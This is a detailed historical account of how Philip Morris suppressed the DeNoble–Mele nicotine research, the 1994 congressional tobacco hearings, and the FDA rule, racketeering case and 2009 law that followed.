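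Rats also press levers for food and sweetened water, however, so the test alone cannot prove that a drug is addictive. It also does not show physical dependence, in which the body adapts to a drug and has withdrawal symptoms when the supply stops. When DeNoble testified, he said, "You cannot prove addiction from a rat", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Say Nicotine Research Was Suppressed* (1994), but he called the result a strong indicator that justified further work.

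### The withdrawn paper

In 1983 DeNoble submitted the rat study to the journal *Psychopharmacology*, which accepted it after peer review, but he then withdrew it. The journal's editor later said that Philip Morris had forced the withdrawal, according to the Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine*. Experts on addiction told the newspaper that the paper would have been the first and best of its kind. The company does not seem to have doubted DeNoble's ability, since it promoted him that August to the level just below its top rank for non-executive scientists.

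In April 1984 Philip Morris closed the laboratory, and both men left. The company's product designers needed to know how nicotine rewarded smokers, but its lawyers were telling juries that people smoked by free choice. A paper from its own laboratory showing that rats would work for nicotine would have helped anyone suing the company.

DeNoble tried again in 1986 with a second manuscript, based partly on the Richmond experiments, and withdrew that one too. According to Barnett, the scientists had agreed as a condition of leaving not to talk to anyone about the work. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Suit Against Tobacco Firms Asks* reported that the scientists said the company had threatened them with legal action if they revealed any of it. Psychopharmacology published a paper by DeNoble and Mele on rats and nicotine in 2006.

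The secrecy was never complete. Before the company stopped them, the scientists had sent a short summary of the work to the organisers of a conference, who kept it. Jack Henningfield, who ran research on addictive drugs at a federal institute, had known of the manuscript for years, and Philip Morris later pointed out that he had cited it in a 1984 review. So a few specialists knew roughly what the rats had done, but they could not say what had happened inside the company afterwards.

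### Kessler's testimony and Waxman's release of the study

Early in 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to consider whether it could regulate cigarettes. Its commissioner, David Kessler, said publicly on 25 February that manufacturers might be controlling nicotine levels. The same month, ABC News reported that companies artificially raised the nicotine in cigarettes. Philip Morris denied this and sued the network for $10 billion.

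Kessler testified before Waxman's Subcommittee on Health and the Environment on 25 March. In the statement published by the FDA, he argued that demand for cigarettes might depend on the companies' choice to keep nicotine at addictive levels rather than on smokers' choice to continue. This mattered legally as well as morally, because the FDA could regulate a product as a drug if the manufacturer intended it to affect the body. Kessler therefore needed evidence of what the companies knew and intended.

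Most of Kessler's evidence came from companies' patents on ways of adding nicotine to tobacco, filters and cigarette paper. He acknowledged that a patent proves a company has thought of a process, but not that it uses it. He also told the subcommittee that in 1983 a manufacturer, later identified as Philip Morris, had suppressed research by one of its own scientists, who had concluded that nicotine was addictive.

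Waxman's staff had heard about DeNoble and Mele from the FDA and obtained a copy of the summary from the researchers who still had it. Waxman released the study at a news conference on Thursday 31 March, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says*. He also announced that he would ask the heads of seven tobacco companies to testify. Barnett said the staff published the study before that hearing because they expected reporters there to write about the clash between the executives and the committee, and they wanted the study to get attention too.

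Philip Morris replied the same day. It denied that its research had found nicotine addictive, denied suppressing the results, and said that DeNoble had published five papers based on his nicotine work there. It admitted telling him once not to publish, because he had not put the manuscript through the company's review. The journal had already accepted that paper, and eleven years later it had still not appeared. Many companies review employees' papers and may delay one that skipped the review, but a delay that long is hard to tell from suppression.

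### Seven executives under oath

The companies' chief executives had declined to testify alongside Kessler in March. Barnett recalled that Waxman then promised an empty chair for anyone who stayed away from the next hearing. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the subcommittee, said he would support subpoenas if they did not come. All seven came. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Cartoonists Take Up Smoking* says that the committee subpoenaed them, but at the hearing the president of American Tobacco referred to Waxman's "letter inviting us".

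The hearing took place on 14 April 1994. The transcript in *Nicotine and Tobacco*, from the American public television series Frontline, opens with Waxman's remark that the heads of the tobacco companies had never before testified together to Congress. He asked whether anyone objected to taking an oath, then swore them in.

William Campbell, the president of Philip Morris USA, spoke first. The fifth of his six points was about DeNoble's study. He said that the manuscript described nicotine as a weak reinforcer, that the rats had not become physically dependent on it, and that DeNoble had later put nicotine in the same class as saccharin and water. He added that other researchers had already reported similar results and that the Surgeon General dated the conclusive evidence to 1981.

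Campbell was right that DeNoble's paper would not have been the first evidence of reinforcement, but its novelty had little to do with the subcommittee's question, which was what Philip Morris knew. His denial of physical dependence was a weaker answer to the charge of addiction. In 1988 the Surgeon General had defined addiction by compulsive use, effects on the mind and reinforcement, without requiring withdrawal symptoms, and had concluded that nicotine met the definition.

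Wyden asked each executive to answer yes or no to whether he believed that nicotine was not addictive. Campbell replied, "I believe nicotine is not addictive, yes," and five of the others gave almost the same answer. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds instead said that cigarettes and nicotine "clearly do not meet the classic definitions of addiction" because they did not intoxicate. Wyden said he would take that as a no and moved on. Johnston was referring to an old definition, which the Surgeon General had used in 1964 to classify smoking as a habit.

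Waxman also asked about disease. Johnston, who had compared cigarettes with coffee, chocolate and Twinkies, said smoking "may" cause lung cancer and that he did not know whether it did. Andrew Tisch of Lorillard stood by his earlier deposition that he did not believe smoking caused cancer.

According to Barnett, the subcommittee's staff had expected the executives to deny that nicotine was addictive. The industry's position was that adults freely chose to smoke, which was hard to maintain if the product took away that choice. An admission would have been news and strengthened the FDA's case, but the denial made the executives look out of touch with what most people, and most smokers, already believed.

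Documents that came out later made the denials look worse. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998) compared the testimony with company papers, including a 1963 memo in which Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that "nicotine is addictive" and that his company was in the business of selling it. Dunn, who had recruited DeNoble, wrote in a memo that cigarette smoke was of course a drug, but warned of "dangerous FDA implications" if that idea spread outside the company. These papers, written decades earlier by other people in the companies, don't show what the seven executives believed in 1994. That became a difficulty for the Justice Department's later perjury inquiry, because the executives had sworn only to their beliefs.

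### Why Philip Morris released the scientists

Waxman's staff had tried to talk to DeNoble and Mele before the hearing but could not because of the secrecy agreements. Barnett was unsure the committee had the votes to subpoena the two scientists, because the tobacco industry had many friends on it. The staff therefore turned to Mike Synar, an Oklahoma Democrat and one of the industry's most persistent critics in Congress.

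On 14 April, Synar used his time to ask Campbell whether Philip Morris would release the two scientists from their agreements. Barnett recalled 28 years later that Synar pointed out that the company's lawyers were sitting just behind Campbell and offered to wait while he consulted them. Synar kept pressing, and Campbell eventually agreed. Synar's file on the hearing, described in the Carl Albert Center's *Tobacco, Subcommittee on Health and the Environment Hearing on Tobacco Regulation* (1994), contains draft questions with his handwritten notes and a strategy for questioning the witnesses.

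Only Philip Morris could release DeNoble from his agreement, because it was a contract between him and the company. Later accounts often credit Congress instead. For example, SourceWatch's *Victor J. DeNoble*, a page on a wiki about corporate influence, says that Congress released him.

We can only infer why the company agreed, but four things probably weighed on Campbell that day. The most immediate was the audience, because a refusal would have made Philip Morris look afraid of what its own scientists would say. Its lawyers had been worrying about publicity for weeks. On 30 March, the day before Waxman released the study, a company lawyer told the board that his most serious concern was that hostile coverage might make jurors more sceptical of the argument that smokers were responsible for their own choices. SourceWatch's *Privileged and Confidential Presentation to the Board* quotes the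 speech.

The study's earlier release also made Synar's request hard to refuse. Synar could ask for the two men's release only because the FDA had traced their work. By 14 April, newspapers had been writing about the experiment for two weeks, and Campbell had just spent part of his opening statement interpreting it. He had quoted the manuscript under oath in the company's defence, so it would have been awkward to explain why its author could not comment. If he believed his own description of the results, he may also have thought that DeNoble would do little harm.

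The threat of a subpoena seems to have mattered less. Wyden's warning on 31 March concerned the executives, not the scientists, and Philip Morris presumably knew, as Barnett did, that there were not enough votes for a subpoena. But a refusal on television might have produced the missing votes, and DeNoble and Mele would then have testified under subpoena, with the company on record as having tried to stop them.

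The claim that the hearing freed the two scientists is true in a limited sense. Nobody had publicly asked for their release before, and Campbell agreed on the spot. But without the study, Synar would have had nobody to ask for, and specialists had had access to the study for ten years without anyone freeing the scientists. If Campbell had refused, the subcommittee might have been able only to complain.

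### The testimony of 28 April

DeNoble and Mele testified two weeks later. According to the description of Synar's papers in the Carl Albert Center's *Tobacco, Subcommittee on Health and the Environment Oversight Hearing on Tobacco Products* (1994), the subcommittee intended the hearing to rebut the seven executives. That July, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Wyden had introduced the hearing by saying that when the industry's research hurt the industry, "the investigators and their data are buttoned up tight".

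The scientists explained the experiments and showed photographs of the rats. They said that Philip Morris had suppressed their results and abruptly closed their laboratory. Steven Parrish, a senior vice president of the company, replied that DeNoble had changed his opinions and now made his findings sound more dramatic than they were.

Parrish had some grounds for this, since the 1983 manuscript contained the cautious passages that Campbell had quoted. But Barnett remembered the rats' appetite for nicotine as "way off the charts", which does not sound like the weak reinforcer Campbell described. Barnett is a lawyer who was recalling the evidence for his own side, and Campbell had picked the most helpful sentences from the manuscript. DeNoble's remark that a rat cannot prove addiction was closer than either account to what the experiment could support. Parrish did not address in his reply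 the closed laboratory or the withdrawn paper, though, which the two scientists could describe better than anybody else.

Henningfield, a government scientist, had already told the subcommittee that nicotine was a reinforcer. DeNoble and Mele could add that Philip Morris had known this from its own research and had stopped that research. The FDA had to show what manufacturers intended, so this was more useful to it than another experiment. DeNoble later helped the agency and testified in the government's racketeering case.

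Barnett thought the hearing changed the press coverage. He estimated that about two thirds of the commentary after 14 April favoured Waxman, while a substantial minority complained of a witch hunt, and that nearly all of it went against the industry after 28 April. He had no figures for this and was on the winning side, but his view that the scientists did more than the executives to shift the argument is plausible. Their testimony gave the public a reason to think that at least one company knew nicotine was addictive, despite the executives' denials.

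Other insiders and documents followed. During the 14 April hearing, someone phoned Waxman's office and suggested asking Brown & Williamson about a genetically modified tobacco. The members did not ask that day, but the staff followed up, and in June Kessler told the subcommittee about a high-nicotine plant the company had developed. Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at Brown & Williamson, later became the industry's best-known defector.

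The testimony was also useful to plaintiffs. In New Orleans, lawyers from up to 50 firms were preparing a class action on behalf of all American smokers, arguing that the companies should have warned smokers that nicotine was addictive. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the two scientists' evidence had given the case "added drama". An appeals court later refused to let the case proceed as a national class action.

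### No statute, and a lost chairmanship

The subcommittee held seven days of hearings on tobacco between 25 March and 23 June 1994, recorded in the three volumes of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Regulation of tobacco products* (1995). Congress passed no law as a result. Waxman had told the executives that his subcommittee would soon act on a bill to restrict smoking in public places, but the bill never became law. The hearings did not change the companies' products or advertising either, although by January 1998 none of the seven executives was still in charge of his company.

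One limit on what the hearings could achieve was the industry's support in Congress, which had also kept Waxman from relying on a subpoena. The industry had lost the argument on television, but it still had allies in both parties, many from states that grew tobacco or made cigarettes. Thomas Bliley, a Virginia Republican from the Richmond area, had obtained an extra five minutes each for Campbell and James Johnston on 14 April. Synar lost his party's primary that September. In November the Republicans won control of the House for the first time in 40 years, and in January 1995 Bliley became chairman of the full committee. Waxman lost his subcommittee chairmanship and with it the power to call hearings.

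The investigation stopped. Waxman had written to Philip Morris on 29 June 1994 to ask for its documents on nicotine manipulation, and the company had refused to provide nearly all of them. He could no longer expect his colleagues to vote for a subpoena. Bliley's committee subpoenaed the industry's documents in 1997, but by then the companies were asking Congress to approve a settlement and had less reason to expect protection.

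### Reading documents on the House floor

Even without a chairmanship, Waxman could still make speeches. At the end of the day's business, House members can reserve up to an hour to speak on any subject, in what the House calls a special order. Party leaders allocate the longer slots, so Waxman needed only his own party's agreement. He used two special orders in July 1995 to disclose Philip Morris documents.

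The New York Times had published a report in June on years of secret nicotine research at the company. The share price fell sharply as investors worried about regulation and lawsuits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Article Delivers a Blow to Philip Morris Stock* (1995). Waxman then released company documents. Barnett said some had come from a lawsuit that Philip Morris had settled on condition that they stay under seal, and that a whistleblower had given them to Waxman's office. The documents included research on children as young as eight or nine, and the idea that smoking might help hyperactive pupils.

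Somebody who publishes sealed papers ordinarily risks a lawsuit or punishment for contempt of court. The Constitution protects members of Congress, who may not be questioned in any other place "for any Speech or Debate in either House." The Supreme Court considered a similar case in 1972, after Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. It held that he was immune for reading them there, but not for arranging for a private publisher to print them.

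Waxman's lawyers therefore advised him that he could read the Philip Morris papers aloud in the House and have them printed in the Congressional Record, the official report of its proceedings, but should not discuss them in interviews. Everyone else could quote the Record freely. The immunity did not cover the person who had supplied the papers, who could still have faced legal action if the company had learned their identity.

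He made the first speech on 24 July. The Congressional Record (1995) for the next day prints several of the documents, which show that the work in DeNoble's laboratory had a long history. In January 1969 the company's psychologists, Dunn among them, planned an informal project, with no budget, to teach a rat to seek out cigarette smoke. Later that year the research centre told the board of directors that people started smoking for social reasons but continued because of the "pharmacological effect of smoke upon the body of the smoker".

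Another researcher proposed warning volunteers that they would receive harmless electric shocks and counting their puffs while they waited. To hide the purpose, he would tell them the study was about smoking and judgement.

The board presentation included a study that bears directly on Campbell's testimony. His sixth point in 1994 was that the government's machine-measured nicotine figures did not mislead consumers, and he dismissed the idea that people compensated for weaker cigarettes by smoking them differently. In 1969 the company's researchers gave about 150 people identical cigarettes for two weeks, then switched half of them to a stronger cigarette and half to a weaker one without telling them. They used the nicotine left in the filters to calculate how much smoke each person had taken in. Consumption at first rose among those given the stronger cigarette and fell among the others,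 but after two weeks both groups were moving back towards their old levels. The researchers told the board that predictions of a smoker's intake from the official tar figures were "very unreliable".

A week later, on 31 July, Waxman (1995) tried to show in *Tobacco and America's Youth* that Philip Morris had put its research to commercial use. The company's scientists had found that natural tobacco smoke contained about 7 parts of nicotine per 100 parts of tar. Smokers found low-tar cigarettes with that ratio weak. In tests in the 1970s, the scientists added nicotine to raise the ratio to about 10 parts or more, and smokers rated the result as acceptable as a Marlboro. Campbell had sworn that the company "does not manipulate nor independently control" nicotine.

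Waxman compared this with federal measurements of a short Benson & Hedges cigarette. Its nicotine-to-tar ratio stayed close to the natural level from 1968 to 1978 but had reached 11 parts per 100 by 1983. The tar was the same as in 1978, but the nicotine had risen from 0.06 to 0.10 milligrams. Merit Ultra Light, a low-tar brand that Philip Morris introduced in 1981, also had a ratio of 11 parts per 100. Lynn Kozlowski, a specialist in low-tar cigarettes at Pennsylvania State University, calculated that the odds of the Benson & Hedges increase being random were less than 1 in 100,000.

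Waxman said that this appeared to prove deliberate manipulation beyond a reasonable doubt. Kozlowski's calculation rules out chance, but it does not show who changed the cigarette or why. Campbell had offered an innocent explanation in 1994, that filters trap more tar than nicotine, so the ratio of nicotine to tar rises as cigarettes get weaker. This does not easily explain why the cigarette's nicotine rose while its tar stayed the same. The amounts were tiny, however, and even after the increase the cigarette delivered less than a tenth of the nicotine it had in 1968. The documents make it likely that the change was intentional, since they record scientists looking for this ratio and plans to use their findings in new designs, but Waxman produced no order to alter the Benson & Hedges.

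Waxman told the House that he could not "provide a complete and final record" because the company had withheld its papers and he had no committee before which to question its employees. A subcommittee chairman could have called the designers to testify. In the previous week, though, the Justice Department had confirmed that a grand jury would consider perjury charges against the executives, and President Clinton had begun to consider how to regulate tobacco.

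## Federal action on tobacco after the hearings: the FDA rule, the racketeering case and the 2009 law

On 11 August 1995, eleven days after Waxman's second speech, the FDA proposed to regulate cigarettes. The proposal and its supporting analysis ran to more than 650 pages, much of it about what cigarette companies wanted nicotine to do. Federal law defines a drug partly as an article, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", so the agency had to prove the manufacturers' intent as well as nicotine's effect on the brain.

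For decades the FDA had said that cigarettes were not drugs unless the seller made health claims for them. In *United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. David A. Kessler*, his sworn testimony for a later lawsuit, Kessler (2004) recalled that a few months after he became FDA commissioner, a colleague suggested regulating tobacco. "I looked at him as if he were crazy", he said. At a briefing on the idea, some officials called it a fool's errand and feared that the industry's friends would cut the agency's budget. Kessler gave the question to a small working group and opened a formal investigation only on 28 February 1994, after members of Congress had asked him to testify.

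### Measuring nicotine

The companies told the FDA that nicotine occurred naturally in tobacco, that they kept it there for taste, and that they did not adjust the amount. That denial mattered because a company that controls a dose presumably has a reason. Alexander Spears of Lorillard told Congress there was "easy proof" of it, since nicotine levels had fallen in step with tar from the 1950s onwards. But the Federal Trade Commission's published tar and nicotine ratings did not support him. Since 1982, the first year in the commission's database, the average nicotine rating of the cigarettes Americans bought had risen while the tar rating had fallen. The commission had never looked for this trend in its own data.

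The FDA's drug laboratory in St Louis measured the nicotine in three versions of Merit, a Philip Morris brand. Nicotine made up 1.46% of the tobacco in the regular version, 1.67% in the light one and 1.99% in the lightest. The nicotine content varied so little between cigarettes that it met the official uniformity standard for pills.

When FDA staff visited the Philip Morris plant in Richmond, company representatives said that tar and nicotine always occurred in a ratio of 15 to 1. That evening, the staff calculated the ratio for one of the lighter brands and found it was closer to 10 to 1. They asked for the formulas the next day, and the company conceded that the ratio could change. Leaves near the top of a tobacco plant contain more nicotine than those lower down, so a manufacturer can raise the nicotine level by using more of the upper leaves. The industry later confirmed that such blending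 was one of its main ways of controlling nicotine.

The FDA learned all this without an insider's help. But measurements could not rule out the industry's claim that companies blended tobacco this way for flavour.

### The informants

Several people who had worked for the companies talked to the FDA in secret, some known to Kessler only by code names. Five scientists later made their identities public: Wigand, from Brown & Williamson, and DeNoble, Mele, William Farone and Ian Uydess, from Philip Morris. The FDA had no power to release them from their secrecy agreements, and Kessler said they were all afraid of the industry. Wigand had particular reason to be afraid, because Brown & Williamson had sued him after dismissing him and had restored his family's health insurance only when he signed a stricter, lifelong secrecy agreement. Senator Frank Lautenberg's *Open Tobacco Hearings Are Needed*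 (1996) reprints the television interview that described this.

Kessler's policy was to treat no informant as reliable until the agency had corroborated their account. DeNoble and Mele helped him understand a set of Philip Morris patents, already found by his staff, on synthetic molecules that resembled nicotine. He had not seen why a cigarette company would want such molecules until the two scientists told him about the search for a safer substitute for nicotine. A manufacturer that valued nicotine only for its taste would have had little use for one.

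The editor of *Psychopharmacology* confirmed to the FDA that the withdrawn papers came from Philip Morris. Internal company documents that Kessler reviewed in 2004 also supported the two men's account. According to one, DeNoble's research "strengthens the adverse case against nicotine as an addictive drug". But the documents also described nicotine as a relatively weak reinforcer under the conditions of the experiment, as Campbell had told Congress.

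Farone, a former director of applied research at Philip Morris, told the FDA that by the early 1980s the companies had established that smokers needed a minimum amount of nicotine, and that they designed light cigarettes to supply it. Uydess described research in Cologne in which Philip Morris recorded smokers' brain waves. He said that the company's blenders used their stocks of tobacco much as a chemist uses a stockroom. Farone gave the agency a signed statement and Uydess a declaration under penalty of perjury, so by 1996 the companies had two named accounts that they could check and dispute.

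Wigand was among the first to tell Kessler about ammonia. Adding a base such as ammonia to tobacco converts some of the nicotine into a "free" form that the body may absorb faster. The FDA then obtained a 1991 Brown & Williamson handbook for leaf blenders, which said that ammonia could release free nicotine and linked this to greater "impact" and satisfaction. A secret R.J. Reynolds report attributed part of Marlboro's success to free nicotine. That was one company's theory about a competitor, and the manufacturers denied that their processing affected free nicotine in smoke. The FDA did not need to settle the chemistry, because research aimed at a stronger effect on smokers was evidence of intent either way.

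### A tobacco plant called Y-1

In CancerNetwork's *Dr. Kessler Talks About His Fight Against Tobacco Industry*, Kessler recalled that an informant he knew as "Research", who would speak only to him, told him to check foreign patents. In his court evidence, Kessler named Wigand as the source of the advice to look for patents on high-nicotine tobacco. An FDA librarian found one in Brazil, written in Portuguese and held by Brown & Williamson. It described a plant called Y-1, whose leaves were about 6% nicotine by weight, roughly twice the usual level.

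In May 1994 FDA officials asked Brown & Williamson whether it had bred tobacco to control nicotine. Its representatives said no, though one of its lawyers, Kendrick Wells, added that the company might have paid for some university studies. They also said that industry agreements made it unfeasible to grow or sell high-nicotine tobacco in the United States. The agency gathered evidence that the company had grown Y-1 in Brazil and shipped it to the United States. When officials presented this evidence at a meeting on 17 June, the company admitted having done so. It had between 3.5 and 4 million pounds of Y-1 in its American warehouses and had used the tobacco in five brands.

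Kessler told Waxman's subcommittee about Y-1 four days later. Brown & Williamson replied that he had exaggerated, that cigarettes containing Y-1 had no more nicotine than its other cigarettes, and that it had stopped using the tobacco several weeks earlier, according to The Virginian-Pilot (1994). DNA Plant Technology, a biotechnology company that had helped develop the plant, also complained that Kessler had distorted its role, according to BioCentury's *DNAP Contests Kessler's Accusations* (1994).

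Brown & Williamson may have been right about the finished cigarettes, but this did not help it much. At the June meeting its representatives had said they aimed to lower tar while keeping nicotine at the same level. A company that breeds a new plant to keep nicotine in its cigarettes wants the nicotine there. The false answer in May made matters worse, as did the timing of the company's decision to abandon its American patent application, about a week before Kessler first testified.

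The FDA would have struggled to find the Y-1 patent without Wigand. The patent was public, but the agency's staff had no reason to search Brazilian records for it until he told them what to look for.

Even so, Kessler said that the evidence became much stronger when he read company documents in May 1994. Merrill Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that Brown & Williamson had hired to sort its internal papers, had taken thousands of pages. The pages included the 1963 memo by the company's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, about selling an addictive drug. Kessler later read a 1972 memorandum by Claude Teague, an R.J. Reynolds research manager, that called the tobacco industry a specialised and "highly ritualized" part of the pharmaceutical industry. He asked his team to his house the next morning, where one of them read parts of it aloud.

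The FDA's final determination had more than 1,250 footnotes citing scientific reports, company papers and public comments. The scientists contributed mainly by telling the agency where to look and what the documents meant.

### The rule of August 1996

Kessler thought that banning cigarettes was impractical when millions of people were addicted. The FDA therefore needed a narrower policy, and company papers helped to suggest one. In 1973 Teague had written that R.J. Reynolds had to win its share of "the youth market" to prosper. A marketing study for an affiliate of Brown & Williamson said of teenage smokers that "addicted they do indeed become". Kessler, a paediatrician, concluded that nicotine addiction usually began in childhood. The agency found that 82% of adult smokers had tried their first cigarette before they were 18, and that people who had not started by then were unlikely ever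 to start.

The proposed rule drew more than 700,000 comments, the most in the agency's history, and the FDA took over a warehouse to handle them. It issued the final rule on 28 August 1996. It applied to cigarettes and smokeless tobacco, and it:

- prohibited sales to anyone under 18 and made shops check the photo identification of buyers younger than 27;
- banned free samples, packs of fewer than 20 cigarettes and, except in adult-only places, vending machines and self-service displays;
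- limited most print advertising to black text on a white background, and kept outdoor advertisements at least 1,000 feet from schools and playgrounds;
- stopped companies from putting brand names on T-shirts and other gifts, or on sponsored concerts and sporting events;
- required every package to carry the words "A Nicotine-Delivery Device for Persons 18 or Older".

The FDA gave three reasons for finding that manufacturers intended nicotine's effects. The effects were so well known that any manufacturer must have foreseen them, consumers smoked mainly to obtain them, and companies had designed cigarettes to deliver an active dose. The FDA could have made the first two arguments without insiders, but the third depended on the scientists and the documents. Their evidence made it much harder for the companies to present themselves as mere sellers of a natural leaf.

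The FDA called the cigarette a device for delivering a drug, which let it use its more flexible powers over medical devices. It could restrict the sale of a device if there was no other way to provide "reasonable assurance of its safety". That phrase fit cigarettes poorly, since the agency itself called them the leading cause of preventable death in the country.

### The Supreme Court's decision

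Manufacturers, retailers and advertisers sued the FDA in North Carolina. In 1997 the trial judge upheld the limits on access and the labelling requirement but struck down the limits on advertising. He put nearly all of the rule on hold during the appeal, leaving the ban on sales to minors in force. The appeals court ruled in 1998 that the FDA had no authority over tobacco, and on 21 March 2000 the Supreme Court agreed, five to four.

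The companies argued that a product was "intended" to affect the body only if the seller claimed that it did. In the majority opinion, reprinted in LSU's *Reading a case closely*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor did not decide this question, concluding that the FDA would lose even if it was right about intent.

O'Connor argued first that the FDA would have to ban cigarettes if the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covered them. Under the Act, the agency may allow a drug or device on the market only if its benefits to the user outweigh its dangers, and the FDA had found cigarettes unsafe for any purpose. But Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965, all written on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. The FDA replied that a ban would be dangerous because addicted smokers would suffer withdrawal and buy worse cigarettes on the black market. O'Connor answered that the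 Act required the agency to judge whether a product was safe for the person using it, not whether banning it would do more harm than good.

Second, she argued that the FDA had repeatedly told Congress it lacked authority over tobacco, and that Congress had passed its own tobacco laws with that in mind while rejecting bills to give the agency the power. She did not believe Congress would have handed the agency a decision of such economic and political importance "in so cryptic a fashion".

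In his dissent, available on FindLaw, Justice Stephen Breyer argued that the Act, read literally, covered cigarettes, and that its purpose was to protect health. The companies objected that a literal reading would also cover air conditioners and thermal pyjamas. Breyer answered that a drug has to act chemically inside the body, as nicotine does. He pointed out that the Act said "intended", not "claimed", and that the FDA already regulated sunscreens and fluoride without express claims by their makers.

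Breyer thought the Act let the FDA regulate tobacco without banning it, and that the later tobacco laws left the agency's authority unchanged. He also thought the FDA had been entitled to change its mind, partly because it now had documents proving what the companies knew. He quoted a Philip Morris scientist's 1972 description of a cigarette pack as "a storage container for a day's supply of nicotine".

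Breyer's reading of "intended" seems more natural, but O'Connor's historical argument is hard to rebut. The FDA had denied having this power for most of the century. The Independent reported at the time that Kessler, in his letter of February 1994, had also acknowledged that regulation could ultimately mean removing high-nicotine cigarettes from the market. The FDA's evidence of smoking's harm strengthened the case against its authority, because the more dangerous cigarettes were, the harder it was to explain how the agency could leave them on sale.

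No justice disputed the FDA's findings of fact. O'Connor wrote that the agency had "amply demonstrated" the threat that tobacco posed to public health. The majority did not need to consider the argument that Wigand, Farone and the others had helped the FDA win. The decision voided the rule, including the ban on sales to minors that had been in force for three years.

### Why nobody faced a perjury charge

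After tobacco executives testified under oath to Waxman's subcommittee in April 1994, Representative Marty Meehan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent the Justice Department a long memorandum asking for a criminal investigation and requested an answer by the end of January 1995. In August 1996, while a grand jury (a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges) was considering the matter, FBI agents delivered subpoenas to Philip Morris executives, most of them at work around Richmond, according to the Los Angeles Times (1996). The Justice Department's task force eventually had more than a dozen lawyers and as many full-time agents.

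Prosecutors in a perjury case must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the witness made a false statement that he did not believe. The executives had testified under oath only about what they believed, so neither scientific evidence nor an old company memo could show that they were lying. PBS reported that the task force dropped the idea of perjury charges because prosecuting anyone for a "belief" was so difficult.

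An insider who had talked privately with an executive might have helped prove perjury. In the television interview Lautenberg reprinted, Wigand said he thought Thomas Sandefur, the head of Brown & Williamson, had perjured himself, because people at the company commonly spoke of being in the nicotine-delivery business. But the company had dismissed Wigand, and Sandefur's lawyers denied Wigand's account of the two men's conversations. A jury would have had to decide which man to believe. Sandefur died in July 1996.

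The investigators turned to whether the industry had conspired to defraud the public and the government. In April 1999, as the five-year limit for perjury charges approached, the Los Angeles Times (1999) wrote that the Justice Department had almost nothing to show for its work. The department closed the criminal investigation that September without charging any of the executives. The wider inquiry led to one conviction, in 1998, when DNA Plant Technology pleaded guilty to conspiring to export tobacco seeds illegally, an offence connected with Y-1.

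### The racketeering case

On 22 September 1999 the Justice Department sued the major cigarette companies and two of their trade organisations. *Statement by Assistant Attorney General David Ogden on the Filing* (1999) traced the alleged misconduct to a January 1954 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where the companies' chief executives agreed on a long-term public relations campaign. The complaint contained more than 100 allegations of mail and wire fraud. An official of the United States Chamber of Commerce called the lawsuit "taxation through litigation".

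The government relied partly on the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a 1970 law against organised crime. It had to prove that the companies had worked together through a pattern of fraud. A civil suit suited the evidence better than a perjury charge because the government had to show only that its case was more likely than not to be true, and it could use anything the companies had told the public, under oath or not. It also did not have to prove what an individual executive believed when he testified.

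The department also wanted to recover billions of dollars the government had spent on smokers' health care. The trial judge, Gladys Kessler (no relation to the former FDA commissioner), dismissed those claims in 2000. The government then asked for $280 billion of the companies' past profits under RICO. In February 2005, during the trial, an appeals court ruled that RICO allowed a judge only to prevent future violations, so the government could not take profits from past ones.

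The trial lasted about nine months. The government's witnesses included the former insiders, and this time the companies' lawyers could cross-examine them. DeNoble testified about his laboratory and Farone about cigarette design. Wigand also testified, as did David Kessler, who described what the FDA had learned from all of them.

In August 2006 Judge Kessler ruled, in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages, that the companies had committed fraud for decades. She found that they had lied about addiction, light cigarettes, their control of nicotine and the health effects of smoking. She accepted the substance of DeNoble's account, finding that Philip Morris had suppressed his research because it threatened the company's position. She also drew on Farone's evidence for her findings about how manufacturers designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine. Her opinion rested on company documents,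 which the scientists helped her interpret. She also severely criticized the industry's lawyers, whom she considered central to the fraud throughout.

She could not fine the companies, and she concluded that the 2005 ruling prevented her from making them pay for a national programme to help smokers quit. Her orders were about what the companies could say and what they had to disclose. In May 2009 the appeals court upheld the judgment against the manufacturers and most of these remedies:

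- a ban on further false statements about cigarettes and health;
- a ban on terms such as "light" and "low tar", which suggested a safer cigarette;
- corrective statements in newspapers, on television, on packs and on company websites;
- continued public access to the companies' internal documents.

The appeals court dismissed the two trade organisations from the case. It also set aside an order to put corrective statements on shop displays, because the judge had not properly considered the effect on retailers. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

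The companies kept contesting the wording of the corrective statements until 2017, when they began to publish them. In one, they stated that cigarette companies had designed cigarettes with enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction. Kessler had raised that possibility with Waxman's subcommittee 23 years earlier.

### The 2009 Act

After O'Connor's opinion, the obvious way forward was for Congress to give the FDA explicit power to regulate tobacco. The Senate voted to do so in 2004 and the House in 2008, but neither bill became law. By 2009 Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency, and Waxman was chairman of the full Energy and Commerce Committee. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported regulation, but several competitors did not, suspecting that advertising limits would help it keep its position. President Barack Obama signed Waxman's bill, the Family Smoking Prevention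 and Tobacco Control Act, on 22 June 2009.

The Act resolved the difficulties that had defeated the FDA in court. It gave the agency authority over tobacco products by name, so officials no longer had to prove what a manufacturer intended. The FDA would judge measures by whether they were appropriate for protecting public health, rather than by whether cigarettes were safe. O'Connor had refused to let it use a similar test. Congress also removed the threat of a ban by barring the agency from prohibiting cigarettes altogether. The agency may order manufacturers to reduce nicotine, but not to zero. The Act also outlawed fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes, though not menthol, and required FDA permission for many new products.

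The 2009 law came 15 years and almost two months after DeNoble and Mele testified on 28 April 1994, and 15 years and one day after Kessler revealed Y-1.

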